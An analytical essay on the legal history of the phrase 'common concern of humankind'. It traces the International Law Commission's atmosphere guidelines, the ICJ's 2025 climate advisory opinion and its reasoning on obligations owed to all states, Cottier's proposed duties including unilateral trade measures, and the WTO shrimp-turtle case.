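Some of this evidence is weak. The 1979 convention and the original ozone treaties predate Resolution 43/53, the 1988 climate resolution, so their drafters could hardly have rejected its wording. The Kyoto Protocol belongs to a convention that already contained the phrase. But the phrase was well known when states negotiated several of the air pollution protocols and the conventions on desertification and mercury. Murphy was also right that Murase was extending the phrase to a subject for which no treaty had used it.

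Donald McRae, the Canadian member, replied that states do not reject a concept by using it in only one treaty on the atmosphere. If they could call climate change a common concern, he saw nothing objectionable in calling atmospheric degradation one too. But he agreed that if the Commission used the phrase, it would have to make its content clear.

This lack of clarity troubled more members than the treaty record did. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3247th meeting* (2015), Wood argued that the Commission should not use the phrase because neither Murase nor any other member knew what it implied in law. Ernest Petrič of Slovenia asked what obligations followed from it and who would bear them. Mahmoud Hmoud of Jordan feared that it could trigger consequences that states were not prepared to accept. He said that if the aim was to establish a duty to cooperate,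 the Commission could simply state that duty.

Hmoud's suggestion to state the duty directly was probably the best argument against guideline 3, because the term "common concern" doesn't tell a government what it has to do. But a direct statement works only if the duty has enough support in existing law. Members were fairly comfortable with the duty to cooperate but much less so with the obligation to protect the atmosphere, which Murphy said Austria, China, France and Spain had refused to accept as an obligation owed to all states.

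Nolte had warned the year before that the Commission should not recognise a principle before establishing its implications. Murase's narrower second report partly reassured him. He thought the Commission could use the phrase despite states' reluctance, but he wanted it in the preamble, with an explanation that would prevent broad readings. The Commission did roughly this six years later.

Other members were willing to keep the phrase as a description. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 3248th meeting* (2015) reports that Concepción Escobar Hernández of Spain called common concern a "factual element" that justified studying the law but was not a legal principle. Marie Jacobsson of Sweden could accept it as a general statement without legal implications. Pavel Šturma of the Czech Republic gave it slightly more weight, as an underlying idea that helps lawyers interpret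 principles that do have content. This is essentially the middle view of common concern, in which the phrase has legal effect only through other rules.

Huang objected that "common concern" could apply to almost any global problem, including terrorism. He also asked how "the degradation of atmospheric conditions" could be a common concern when he was certain that 90% of the world's population had never heard of it. This second objection is less convincing, because people breathe the air whether or not they have heard the term.

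A few members wanted more than Murase proposed. Pedro Comissário Afonso, from Mozambique, still preferred common heritage and found Murase's reasons for rejecting it no stronger than before. Chris Peter, from Tanzania, had supported common heritage until Murase's assurance about obligations won him over. The same assurance made guideline 3 seem pointless to Murphy.

### From a guideline to the preamble

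The International Law Commission's *3249th meeting* (2015) contains Murase's count of the speakers when the debate ended on 12 May: twelve supported sending all five guidelines to the Drafting Committee, and ten supported sending only some. Seven of the ten opposed sending guidelines 3 and 4. But several of the twelve, including Nolte and McRae, also favoured or were open to moving common concern to the preamble. Murase accepted the move as the majority's recommendation and withdrew guideline 4 for further work.

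Murase's revised preamble still called the degradation of atmospheric conditions a common concern of humankind. Wood agreed to the move only on the basis that the Commission was not necessarily endorsing those exact words. Murase, in summing up, again spoke of the phrase imposing general obligations on states. Hmoud noticed this and said he had not heard any member endorse that idea.

Moving the phrase to the preamble was the more lasting defeat for Murase, because there it could only help to explain the obligations to protect and to cooperate. If common concern had been a guideline alongside those obligations, readers could have treated it as their source.

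### "A pressing concern"

The Drafting Committee then replaced the phrase. The new recital called protecting the atmosphere from pollution and degradation "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole". Eduardo Valencia-Ospina, from Colombia, had used almost the same words on 8 May 2015. The Commission provisionally adopted the text on 2 June.

In its commentary, the Commission acknowledged that common concern had some support in treaties and scholarship, but considered its legal consequences still unclear. It wanted the recital to state the gravity of the problem as a fact rather than as a norm prescribing what states should do. It had also already used wording similar to its substitute for "common concern" as a test for choosing new topics.

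The substitute wording was not obviously safer. It echoed the *Barcelona Traction* judgment on obligations owed to all states, so a lawyer could have used it to argue that every state has a legal interest in the atmosphere. The Commission seems to have been avoiding the academic literature on "common concern" more than the idea that everyone has a stake in the atmosphere.

Murphy's case against "common concern of humankind" weakened within months, because states used the phrase again in the Paris Agreement in December 2015. The Commission nevertheless kept "pressing concern" in the preamble when it adopted the text and twelve guidelines on first reading in 2018.

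### How the phrase came back

The Commission asked governments and international organisations to comment on the 2018 text, and some governments wanted common concern restored. The Paris Agreement had made it easier for them to argue that the phrase was ordinary treaty language. Murase took the comments into account in his sixth report, which he introduced to the Commission in April 2021. The members discussed it over seven meetings and adopted the final text on 27 May. Its third recital reads: "Considering that atmospheric pollution and atmospheric degradation are a common concern of humankind".

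In its *Statement on "Report of the ILC on the work of its 72nd session"*, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed the replacement of "pressing concern".

| Text | Place | What the concern is | Description | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murase's proposal, early May 2015 | Guideline 3 | Degradation of atmospheric conditions | "a common concern of humankind" | Supplements two general obligations, according to Murase |
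| Murase's revision, 12 May 2015 | Preamble | Degradation of atmospheric conditions | "a common concern of humankind" | Members disagreed |
| Provisional text of June 2015 and first reading, 2018 | Preamble | Protection of the atmosphere from pollution and degradation | "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole" | A statement of fact |
| Second reading, 2021 | Preamble | Atmospheric pollution and degradation | "a common concern of humankind" | Creates no rights or obligations "as such" |

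In 2015, the Commission removed the guideline on the "common concern of humankind" and dropped the phrase itself. It later restored the phrase, but only as a recital in the preamble.

The Commission's commentary further limits the recital. It explains that the phrase "common concern of humankind" reflects a concern that air pollution and atmospheric degradation may affect everyone, and that legal scholars disagree about the phrase's scope, content and consequences. The phrase "identifies a problem that requires cooperation from the entire international community", but including it "does not create, as such, rights and obligations". In particular, it does not entail obligations owed to all states "in the context of the draft guidelines".

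The 2021 wording also addresses one of the practical objections from 2015. Mathias Forteau, the French member, had complained that the phrase could cover isolated local pollution. The final guidelines define atmospheric pollution by its significant harmful effects beyond the state of origin, so smoke that harms only the town producing it is not a common concern.

In treaties, states had called climate change a common concern, but the Commission's recital also covers air pollution that crosses borders and damage to the ozone layer. The commentary supports this by citing the conventions on desertification and mercury as examples of "similar language". Murphy had cited the same two conventions as evidence that states avoided the phrase "common concern". His description was more accurate, since neither convention contains the phrase.

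### The duties that survived without it

The final text includes both of the general obligations that Murase wanted common concern to support. Guideline 3 obliges states to protect the atmosphere by using due diligence and taking "appropriate measures" against pollution and degradation, in accordance with applicable international law. Guideline 8 obliges them to cooperate with each other and with relevant international organisations, "as appropriate". Guideline 4 also obliges them to ensure an environmental impact assessment of proposed activities likely to do significant harm to the atmosphere.

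These guidelines are more cautious than Murase's first drafts. Guideline 3 now requires only due diligence rather than unqualified protection, which largely meets Forteau's objection that states cannot avoid polluting the air altogether. Hmoud was also right that the Commission could state the duties directly. None of those duties depends on the recital, so the Commission could have deleted "common concern" again without changing them.

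The final text also loosened the 2013 restrictions. The Commission still set aside the polluter-pays principle, the precautionary principle and differentiated responsibilities. But it dropped the 2015 draft's exclusion of particular substances such as black carbon (soot), and it also dropped the promise not to fill gaps in treaties. Sand and Wiener had feared that excluding soot would make the Commission look irrelevant or even ridiculous. The final definition of atmospheric pollution covers "substances or energy", which is broad enough to include soot.

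Critics of the understanding were therefore partly right, because it kept the Commission from addressing the questions that matter most in a dispute, such as who pays for the damage and how much more rich countries must do. But it did not stop the Commission from stating general obligations or using the phrase "common concern". The main obstacle to guideline 3 was that even sympathetic members could not say what legal effect the phrase would have.

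### Does its return show acceptance?

Ahmad and Bogdanova, who support the doctrine of common concern, see the return of the phrase as a sign that it has gained acceptance. Their view has some support. In 2014 most of the states that commented objected to the phrase, but by the second reading governments were asking for it. The Commission applied the phrase to a wider set of problems than any treaty does, and its commentary connects the phrase to the need for cooperation, which is the first duty in Ahmad and Bogdanova's doctrine.

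However, this acceptance was mostly limited to the phrase itself. In 2015, Jacobsson and others had been willing to accept common concern as a statement without legal consequences, and the 2021 commentary treated it almost exactly that way. A problem can require cooperation in practice without creating a legal duty to cooperate, and the Commission put that duty in guideline 8. The phrase's return is therefore good evidence that it no longer alarms governments as it did in 2014, but only weak evidence that they accept duties flowing from it.

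The disclaimer is also limited, because the Commission wrote only that the phrase creates no rights or obligations "as such", and its remark about obligations owed to all states covers only the guidelines themselves. A court could still use the phrase to help interpret a duty in the climate convention, or find on other grounds that states owe such obligations, since the Commission did not try to settle either question.

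The guidelines do not bind states. The Commission recommended that the General Assembly take note of them in a resolution and annex them to it, but did not propose a treaty. Greece introduced the draft resolution in the Sixth Committee on 18 November 2021 (UN General Assembly, 2021), and the Assembly adopted it in December. The annexed *Guidelines on the protection of the atmosphere* (UN General Assembly, 2021) include the restored recital.

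## The 2025 climate opinion of the International Court of Justice

In 2021, the International Law Commission restored the phrase "common concern of humankind" to its atmosphere guidelines and left courts free to decide whether states owe climate duties to the whole international community. The International Court of Justice decided this in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It held that states owe their customary duties to protect the climate to all other states, and that the parties to the climate treaties owe their treaty duties to each other. The Court also recalled the phrase "common concern of humankind", but lawyers disagree about how much it contributed to the result.

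### The phrase in earlier climate cases

Several courts had ruled on climate change without mentioning common concern. In *The Common Concern of Humanity*, Omar Grech, an international lawyer at the University of Malta, cites the Dutch Supreme Court, which held that the Netherlands had a binding duty to cut its emissions, and Germany's Constitutional Court, which linked climate change to fairness between generations. Grech considers these rulings consistent with the idea of common concern, but they are also evidence that judges can reach strong conclusions about climate duties without it.

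The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did use the phrase in an advisory opinion of 21 May 2024 on what parties to the Law of the Sea Convention must do about greenhouse gases that harm the ocean. According to Grech, the tribunal recalled that climate change is a "common concern of mankind" mainly as context. Because the convention already obliges its parties to protect the marine environment and to cooperate in doing so, the tribunal did not need to derive these duties from the phrase.

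The European Court of Human Rights relied more on the phrase in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (April 2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individual women argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court rejected the four women's individual claims because it did not think climate change affected them personally to a high enough degree. It allowed the association to sue, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

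According to Grech, the European Court of Human Rights used common concern both to widen standing and to interpret Switzerland's obligations. Normally only a victim can complain to the court, which works badly for a harm that affects nearly everyone. The judges gave common concern, along with the need to share burdens between generations, as a reason to let associations bring climate cases. Switzerland's duty itself came from the European Convention on Human Rights. Because the case involved people suing their own government, it left open what states owe each other.

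### What the Court had to answer

Law students from Pacific island states began campaigning for an opinion in 2019, and Vanuatu took up the idea. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires states to do to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are for states that cause significant harm to it. Lang and Koecke, in *Rising to the Occasion*, count 132 co-sponsors of the request and 96 states that spoke at the hearings in December 2024, the most in the Court's history. The opinion was unanimous, as were only four of the Court's earlier advisory opinions.

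Common concern first mattered when the Court decided how broadly to read these questions. Uhm (2025), in *The ICJ Gives 'Common Concern' Principle Legal Teeth*, notes that in paragraph 95 the Court included the conduct of companies and other private actors under a state's jurisdiction. The Court linked this broad scope to the General Assembly's description of climate change as a common concern. Common concern therefore affected which conduct the Court examined, but later in the opinion the Court based the requirement that states regulate private emitters on the duty to prevent harm.

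The United States, Japan and Russia argued that the climate treaties displaced other rules on climate change. The Court disagreed, partly because the treaties' preambles refer to other rules and principles. It could therefore start from customary law. If it had accepted the argument, the treaties would have been the only source of climate duties, and the Court would probably have relied much more on their recitals about common concern.

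The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) explains that customary law requires each state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state must have rules that can achieve deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions by public and private operators, and it must monitor and enforce those rules. It must also assess the climate effects of particularly significant projects before they go ahead. The standard depends partly on a state's means, so it rises as the state develops.

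Paragraph 285 of the opinion contains one of the more direct uses of common concern. The Court noted that states need to pursue technical cooperation and share knowledge, a fairly modest requirement, because the science is complicated and because climate change is "an issue of common concern".

The Court also explained how customary law relates to the climate treaties. A state that complies fully and in good faith with the treaties probably meets most of its customary duties. A state outside them, such as the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement, may still meet those duties if it cooperates in an equivalent way. Otherwise it has the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary duties.

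### The duty to cooperate

The Court dealt with cooperation in paragraphs 301 to 308. It began by recalling that customary law obliges states to cooperate in protecting the environment. It had stressed this duty in its 2022 judgment on the Silala, a river that Chile and Bolivia share, because some shared resources need continuous cooperation between the states that share them.

In paragraph 302 the Court reasoned that this applies even more to the climate system, which it called "a resource shared by all States". The description is surprising because the negotiators in 1992 had avoided settling the climate's legal status. It sounds closer to common heritage than to common concern, although the Court drew no conclusions about ownership from it.

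According to the Court, the duty to cooperate requires states to act in good faith and take account of other states' situations when they decide on their own measures. They don't have to conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to reach "appropriate forms of collective action". They must also cooperate to achieve concrete emission targets or a method for working out each state's contribution. The duty applies to every state, though more strongly to those with greater responsibility and means.

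Paragraph 306 is probably the most important for the old argument about sovereignty. States keep some discretion over how they regulate emissions, but they can't present their effort as "an entirely voluntary contribution which cannot be subjected to scrutiny". In 1989, David Attard asked whether a state could still refuse internationally agreed limits by calling its emissions a domestic matter. After the Court's opinion, such a refusal would be hard to defend, although a state can still argue about how much it should do.

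In paragraph 307, the Court held that the customary duties to cooperate and to prevent harm are a standard for judging whether existing treaties still serve their purpose and whether states need to take further collective action, including new treaty commitments. Governments therefore cannot assume that the Paris Agreement is enough merely because they all signed it.

Paragraph 308 has two sentences. The Court first wrote, "Climate change is a common concern", and then called cooperation "a pressing need and a legal obligation". Uhm reads this as tying common concern directly to the customary duty to cooperate. The order of the sentences supports that reading, but the Court did not write that the second followed from the first. It had already established the duty in paragraph 301 and based it, in paragraph 306, on states' recognition that they depend on each other.

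Even so, the passage gives supporters of Ahmad and Bogdanova's doctrine an authoritative text they had lacked, one that puts common concern next to a binding duty to cooperate. That duty constrains states. Jahn and Suchantke describe prevention as an internal limit on states' "carbon sovereignty" and cooperation as an external one. A state still owns its coalfields under both limits, but there is less it may decide about them alone.

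### Two arguments in paragraph 440

In paragraphs 439 to 443, the Court considered who may complain of a breach. It gave one argument about customary law and another about the treaties in paragraph 440.

In its argument from customary law, the Court first said that certain rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system" may create obligations owed to all states. It added that all states have a common interest in protecting global environmental commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. It concluded that states owe the international community as a whole their obligations to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, in particular the duty to prevent significant harm across borders. The Court did not refer to common concern in this argument.

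In its treaty argument, the Court recalled that the climate convention and the Paris Agreement both acknowledge climate change as "a common concern of humankind", and that the Paris Agreement seeks to strengthen "a global response". It inferred that the two treaties protect an essential interest of all states in safeguarding the climate system. Each party therefore owes its obligations under them to all the other parties.

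The authority behind the customary argument concerns common heritage. *Open the Floodgates* (Urs, 2025) traces the Court's only citation on this point to a commentary by the International Law Commission, which refers to rules on "common spaces, in particular common heritage regimes". The Commission relied on the law of the sea tribunal's 2011 opinion on the seabed. The Court changed "common spaces" to "global common goods" and added the climate system as an example. It thus used a precedent about places that no state owns to support a duty that applies inside national borders, for example to power stations.

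Urs calls the citation misleading because members of the Commission disagreed in 2018 about whether states owe everyone the obligation to protect the atmosphere. This is a fair criticism of the Court's reasoning, but the result may still be right, since greenhouse gases have the same effects whether or not someone owns the place they come from.

The treaty argument follows a more familiar method, in which the Court examines a treaty's object and purpose to decide whether the treaty protects an interest that all its parties share. The Court had already done this for the Torture Convention in 2012 and the Genocide Convention in 2022. Neither convention describes its subject as a common concern of humankind, so a treaty doesn't need the phrase to create obligations owed to all its parties.

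The phrase probably isn't sufficient either. In paragraph 325 the Court quoted the biodiversity convention's recital that conserving biological diversity is a common concern of humankind. It then discussed the convention's obligations, but did not conclude that parties owe them to each other as a group. The Court was answering a question about climate change, so its silence doesn't mean it rejected that conclusion, but it does suggest that the judges were not applying a general rule that every declared common concern produces such obligations.

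### Which obligations do states owe to everyone?

Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, welcome the Court's conclusion but find its reasoning thin. They point out that the Court first accepted that only "certain" rules about common goods create obligations owed to all states, then relied on states' common interest in protecting those goods. But states have a common interest in every common good, more or less by definition, so that interest cannot explain which rules qualify.

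In earlier cases the Court had also mentioned the importance of the rights involved, or the risk that no state would be able to complain if only a specially affected state could do so. Urs thinks the Court has dropped these extra requirements, so that a common interest is now enough. Jackson and Paddeu, more charitably, think the second requirement may be implicit, because damage to a common good may not affect any one state in particular.

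The treaty argument has a similar problem. In paragraph 440 the Court referred to "the obligations of States under these treaties", which appears to mean all of them. In paragraph 441 it referred only to "the main mitigation obligations", those to limit climate change. Jackson and Paddeu ask whether the second statement narrows the first or gives an example.

The answer would matter if, for example, a rich state failed to provide climate finance. On the broad reading, any other party could complain, even one with no claim to the money. On the narrow reading, such a party might not be able to, because the duty to provide finance is not itself a duty to cut emissions. On either reading, any other party could complain if a state failed to cut its emissions as required.

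These uncertainties go beyond the climate treaties. James Crawford, an Australian international lawyer whom Jackson and Paddeu quote, suspected that all international obligations protect a collective interest in some sense. If a collective interest is enough, nearly every multilateral treaty might qualify. A declaration of common concern could serve as written evidence that the parties saw their interest as shared. It would help most in a treaty whose purpose was otherwise ambiguous, but the shared interest in a stable climate is fairly obvious without it.

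The International Law Commission may clarify the law on obligations owed to all states. It has placed the identification and consequences of these obligations on its long-term programme of work, a proposal that Urs notes came from its Japanese member. However, a topic on that programme can wait years before the Commission takes it up.

### What a state without losses of its own may ask for

A state injured by a breach can ask the responsible state to stop, to guarantee that it won't repeat the breach, and to make reparation for the damage. Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as a formal apology. In paragraph 443 the Court held that an uninjured state can make most of these requests too, but can ask for reparation only for the injured state or for the others whom the obligation protects.

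Suppose an industrial state breaches its duty of due diligence by leaving its power companies almost unregulated. Two states complain. One is a low-lying island whose harbour suffered $300 million of flood damage, and the other is a distant inland state that can prove no losses. Suppose also that a court attributes 2% of the harbour's damage to the breach.

The island can claim $6 million for itself. It can also demand that the industrial state regulate the companies and, in appropriate circumstances, promise not to repeat the breach. The inland state can make the same two demands and can ask the industrial state to pay the island the $6 million, but it cannot claim any of the money for itself. If the court found a breach but no sufficient link between the breach and the flood, neither state could obtain compensation, though both could still ask the industrial state to comply.

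The 2% is invented, and assuming it skips the hardest part of such a case, which is proving causation. The island would have to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its damage. Scientists can often establish whether climate change contributed to a flood, but attributing part of the damage to one state's wrongful conduct is much harder. The Court left this to individual cases. It refused to presume a causal link but rejected the argument that proving one is impossible. If only the amount of damage is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a lump sum based on the available evidence and fairness.

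A finding of responsibility does not require damage. The inland state's right to complain could therefore matter in practice, because that state could challenge a weak climate policy without tracing any particular loss to the policy. In paragraph 446, the Court suggested that a competent court could order a state with an inadequate climate target under the Paris Agreement to adopt an adequate one.

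The International Law Commission included the right to seek reparation for others in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, but admitted that this involved "a measure of progressive development", meaning that existing law did not fully support it. Jackson and Paddeu find that the Court has now recognised the right for the first time, without citing any state practice. They see a good reason for the right, because somebody has to be able to demand that the wrongdoer repair the damage when a breach harms the environment but injures no individual state.

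It is still unclear whether the island could bring its own claim if the inland state sued first and lost. A court would also need a way to get the money to the people who suffered the harm. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that, depending on the case, it might go through the UN Secretariat or the Loss and Damage Fund, which helps developing countries deal with climate damage. They noted in April 2026 that applicants in three pending cases, on genocide and torture, were seeking reparation on behalf of victims. Those cases may settle some of these questions before any climate case does.

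It may also be hard to find a state that climate change has not injured. Urs argues that some breaches affecting the atmosphere could injure every state to which the obligation is owed. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf criticised his colleagues for not examining whether small island states and other particularly affected countries should count as injured. If they count as injured, they can claim on their own behalf and need the rule on obligations owed to all less. The inland state in the example also has heatwaves and droughts, so its main difficulty may be proving its losses.

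### The need for jurisdiction

A state with a right to complain still needs a court that has the power to hear the complaint. The International Court of Justice can decide a case between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction in some way. States can choose whether to give this consent under the climate convention, and very few have. The United States, China and Russia have not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction either, so the inland state could not simply sue one of them there over its emissions.

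This partly explains which cases states have brought so far. The Genocide Convention and the Torture Convention both have clauses that let states bring disputes to the Court, and most recent claims on behalf of a common interest rely on one of these clauses. Jackson and Paddeu found only one case, Nicaragua's against Germany over the occupied Palestinian territory, that was based even partly on customary obligations owed to all states.

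The Law of the Sea Convention may offer a better route for climate claims. It has a compulsory procedure for many disputes, and the Court agreed with the law of the sea tribunal that greenhouse gas emissions can count as marine pollution. But a claim under the convention would have to concern harm to the sea, and the United States has not joined it.

States can also complain outside court, for example by formally demanding that another state cut its emissions. It is disputed whether a state that has suffered no losses may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful. The 2025 opinion does not bind any state, so a claimant would have to persuade another court to adopt its reasoning. However, a government would find it difficult to dismiss a unanimous interpretation of existing law by the UN's principal court.

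### Was it a breakthrough for common concern?

Grech thinks the Court made common concern part of its legal reasoning for the first time and used it to connect environmental law with human rights and the rules on obligations owed to all states. He describes the phrase as entering "the kingdom of law", an image he takes from a remark by Judge Manfred Lachs at the 1990 meeting in Malta. Uhm goes further, calling common concern a legal principle with concrete implications and emphasising that the Court mentioned it eleven times.

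The number of times the Court mentions "common concern" is weak evidence, since some of the mentions are quotations from treaties. A more useful test is what would change if the Court had left the phrase out.

| Part of the opinion | What the phrase does | Would the result stand without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 95: scope of the questions | Supports a broad reading | Probably, because the questions were already broad |
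| Paragraph 285: sharing technical knowledge | One of two reasons | Probably, because the scientific reason remains |
| Paragraph 308: duty to cooperate | Introduces the conclusion | Yes, because customary law already contains the duty |
| Paragraph 325: biodiversity convention | Appears in a quotation | Yes |
| Paragraph 440: customary duties owed to all states | Absent | Yes |
| Paragraph 440: treaty duties owed to all parties | Helps to show the treaties' purpose | Probably, but with less support in the text |

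On this evidence, the narrower reading is more convincing. The duties come from harm prevention, cooperation and the treaties' own articles, and states owe them to everyone because they share an interest in the climate. Common concern describes that shared interest well, and in the treaty argument it is also evidence that the parties recognised the interest. Völkerrechtsblog's *Mirage of Legality, Miracle of Legitimacy* also supports this reading, observing that the Court only reaffirmed states' general obligation to prevent significant harm and use due diligence.

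Grech himself accepts that the Court did not call common concern a binding rule of custom. His claim that the concept helped the Court interpret the climate treaties is easier to defend. The Court used the recitals as evidence of the treaties' purpose, in support of a conclusion with large consequences for standing. A political label would not normally have this effect, and the Court's use of the phrase fits the middle view, which holds that it has legal effect through other rules.

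The opinion also partly vindicates Shinya Murase. In 2014 he predicted that common concern would lead to obligations enforceable on behalf of all, but members of the International Law Commission made him back down. The Court reached much the same result for the climate, though it established the obligations under customary law without using the phrase "common concern". This is roughly what Mahmoud Hmoud had recommended when he told the Commission to state any duties directly.

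### Could the opinion make states more cautious?

According to Lang and Koecke, the critics Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz fear "unintended chilling effects" on climate negotiations and damage to the progress states have made through the Paris Agreement. Bodansky is an American international lawyer, and Biniaz was for many years a leading climate lawyer at the US State Department.

The history of common concern makes this fear plausible. States accepted the phrase in 1988 and 1992 largely because it committed them to so little. More than thirty years later, the Court cited it in support of every party's right to complain if another breaches its main climate obligations. A cautious government could respond by examining recitals as closely as articles, or by refusing vague wording that it would once have accepted to close a deal. Urs expects states also to become more reluctant to accept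 courts' jurisdiction over environmental disputes.

Lang and Koecke reply that climate change should not be the one issue on which courts decline to clarify the law. They add that the Court was careful, since it relied on established principles and did not decide whether any particular state had broken them. They answer the charge that the Court exceeded its role better than the prediction about diplomacy, because a careful opinion can still make negotiators nervous. So far the prediction is hard to test, because countries have many other reasons to be difficult in negotiations.

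Lang and Koecke quote another critic, Mario Prost, who called the Court's opinion "weak" and full of omissions and inconsistencies. His criticism is fair on common concern, because the Court never defined the phrase or explained how a problem qualifies as one. It could leave this out because nobody seriously disputes that climate change affects all states, but the opinion is therefore a poor guide to less obvious cases.

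### Courts and the General Assembly since the opinion

National courts began to cite the opinion within months. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that Canada's Federal Court, in a case that Indigenous chiefs brought against the government, acknowledged that the opinion did not bind it but that it could let the opinion influence interpretation. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that a Dutch court also cited the opinion when it ruled that the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the inhabitants of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean.

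Both cases concern what a government owes people under its own authority. They are evidence that the opinion affects how judges think about climate duties, but they don't test whether one state can sue another on behalf of everyone.

In January 2026, Vanuatu presented a draft UN resolution to put the opinion into practice. Internazionale reports that the United States campaigned for Vanuatu to withdraw it, and The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* describes significant changes to the text during negotiations. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 20 May by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it (allAfrica, 2026).

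The resolution welcomes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", as quoted in IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. This wording implies that the duties were already binding on states. The resolution also restates the consequences of a breach, including cessation, guarantees and reparation, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

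With 141 votes in favour, the resolution is fairly good evidence of what most states believe the law to be. But the opponents include several major producers of fossil fuels. The Assembly had adopted the original request in 2023 without a vote, so some governments that had not opposed requesting the opinion were evidently unwilling to endorse it.

They also limited the follow-up. The UN Secretary-General is due to report in 2027, but Climate Rights International (2026) points out that the follow-up process may not assess whether states are complying or determine who is responsible for a breach. The resolution thus endorses the rules on responsibility but creates no UN procedure for applying them. A state that wants to use its right to complain will have to find a court with jurisdiction and bring the case itself.

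## Trade measures taken by one state in the name of a common concern

A state that cannot find a court to hear its complaint about another state's emissions may still be able to put pressure on that state by restricting access to its own market. Thomas Cottier thinks that recognising a common concern should let states do this, within limits, and should eventually oblige them to.

### Cottier's threshold and three duties

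In *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Cottier contrasts trade agreements with environmental ones. States mostly keep trade agreements because each of them gets something in return, such as access to a foreign market. When a country cuts its emissions, everyone benefits, including countries that do nothing. Cottier argues that governments therefore tend to wait and leave the cost to others, and that repeating the phrase "common concern" in treaties has not changed this.

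In *The Emerging Principle of Common Concern*, Cottier (2012) held that a common concern must cross borders, require collective action and meet a threshold of likely harm to global peace, stability or welfare. He expected governments to settle which problems qualify by making claims that others accept or reject through their words and actions.

Once states have recognised a common concern, they would have three duties, the first of which is to cooperate. According to Bogdanova's *Unilateral Sanctions in International Law and the Enforcement of Human Rights* (2022), this duty requires states to share relevant information, negotiate in good faith and give reasons if talks fail. It also requires them to divide the burden according to their means and help each other carry out what they agree.

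The second duty is to act at home, which Cottier calls "homework". A state must carry out its international commitments and adopt measures of its own, as far as its resources allow. Some of these measures may affect people abroad, such as a rule that admits foreign goods only if their producers meet certain environmental standards.

The third duty is to secure compliance by others. If a state breaks its commitments or lets others do all the work, other states should respond, alone if necessary. Trade restrictions are the most obvious means. However, a state may act alone only after attempts at cooperation have failed.

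Cottier has become bolder about this third duty. In 2012 he distinguished a right to act from a duty to act, and thought that whether a duty could exist outside humanitarian emergencies needed much more debate. According to the summary of *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind* (2021), the principle "obliges states to act and take countermeasures, subject to proportionality".

His main precedent for a duty to act is the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. He cites NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya as its first application. But the Security Council had authorised that intervention, so it is weak support for a duty to act alone.

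### How much of this is existing law?

| Duty | Existing law | What Cottier would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Treaty duties and, for the environment, a customary duty to cooperate in good faith | The duty would follow from recognising any common concern, and would cover carrying out agreements as well as negotiating them |
| Act at home | Duties to perform treaties and to use due diligence against cross-border environmental harm | A duty to act even where no treaty requires it, including through laws that affect conduct abroad |
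| Secure compliance | A right to complain about some breaches, and to restrict trade within the exceptions in trade agreements | A right, and eventually a duty, to act against free riders |

In 2014 Cottier and colleagues accepted that common concern did not yet imply any specific obligation beyond a general one to cooperate. The 2025 climate opinion confirmed versions of the first two duties for climate change, but mainly under customary law, so it doesn't show that recognising a common concern creates duties in other fields.

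International law normally requires some link between a state and the foreign conduct it wants to regulate. A competition authority, for example, can act against a foreign cartel that raises domestic prices. In the most radical proposal, Cottier and colleagues would drop this requirement for common concerns and ask only whether the conduct damages the common concern. A government could then act against a heavily polluting factory abroad without showing any particular effect at home.

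They also set a limit by requiring states to respect their existing treaties, including those of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A trade measure that breaks WTO rules would stay unlawful even if it served a common concern. Within those rules, though, states would have to use the rights they have. For example, a government that could lawfully favour low-carbon imports would have to do so.

Ahmad and Bogdanova report Cottier's view that the doctrine compels no state to subscribe to it. This view is hard to reconcile with the third duty, because the states most likely to face restrictions are those that never subscribed.

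### The shrimp and turtle dispute

Long before Cottier developed his doctrine, the WTO had to decide how far one country may go to protect a resource abroad. Shrimp trawlers often drown sea turtles in their nets. In the late 1980s the United States began requiring its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, grids that guide turtles out through an opening in the net. A 1989 law banned imports of shrimp from countries without comparable protection. The government at first applied the ban only to the Caribbean and western Atlantic, but a US court made it extend the ban worldwide from May 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

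A ban of this kind normally violates the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on goods. Article XX of the GATT contains exceptions, including one for measures relating to the conservation of "exhaustible natural resources". A government relying on an exception must also satisfy the article's opening paragraph, which forbids disguised restrictions on trade and "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail".

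In October 1998 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, accepted the purpose of the ban but not the way the United States applied it. It held that living creatures can be exhaustible resources, and noted that all seven species of sea turtle were on the list of animals most at risk from international trade. It did not decide whether the exception has a territorial limit, but found that the turtles' migration through US waters, among others, gave the United States a "sufficient nexus" with them.

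The ban failed under the opening paragraph, for several reasons:

- The United States in effect required other countries to adopt its own programme, whatever the conditions in their waters.
- It refused shrimp from countries it had not certified, even if the boat that caught the shrimp had used the device.
- It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four complainants.
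- Caribbean countries had three years to adapt, while the complainants had about four months.
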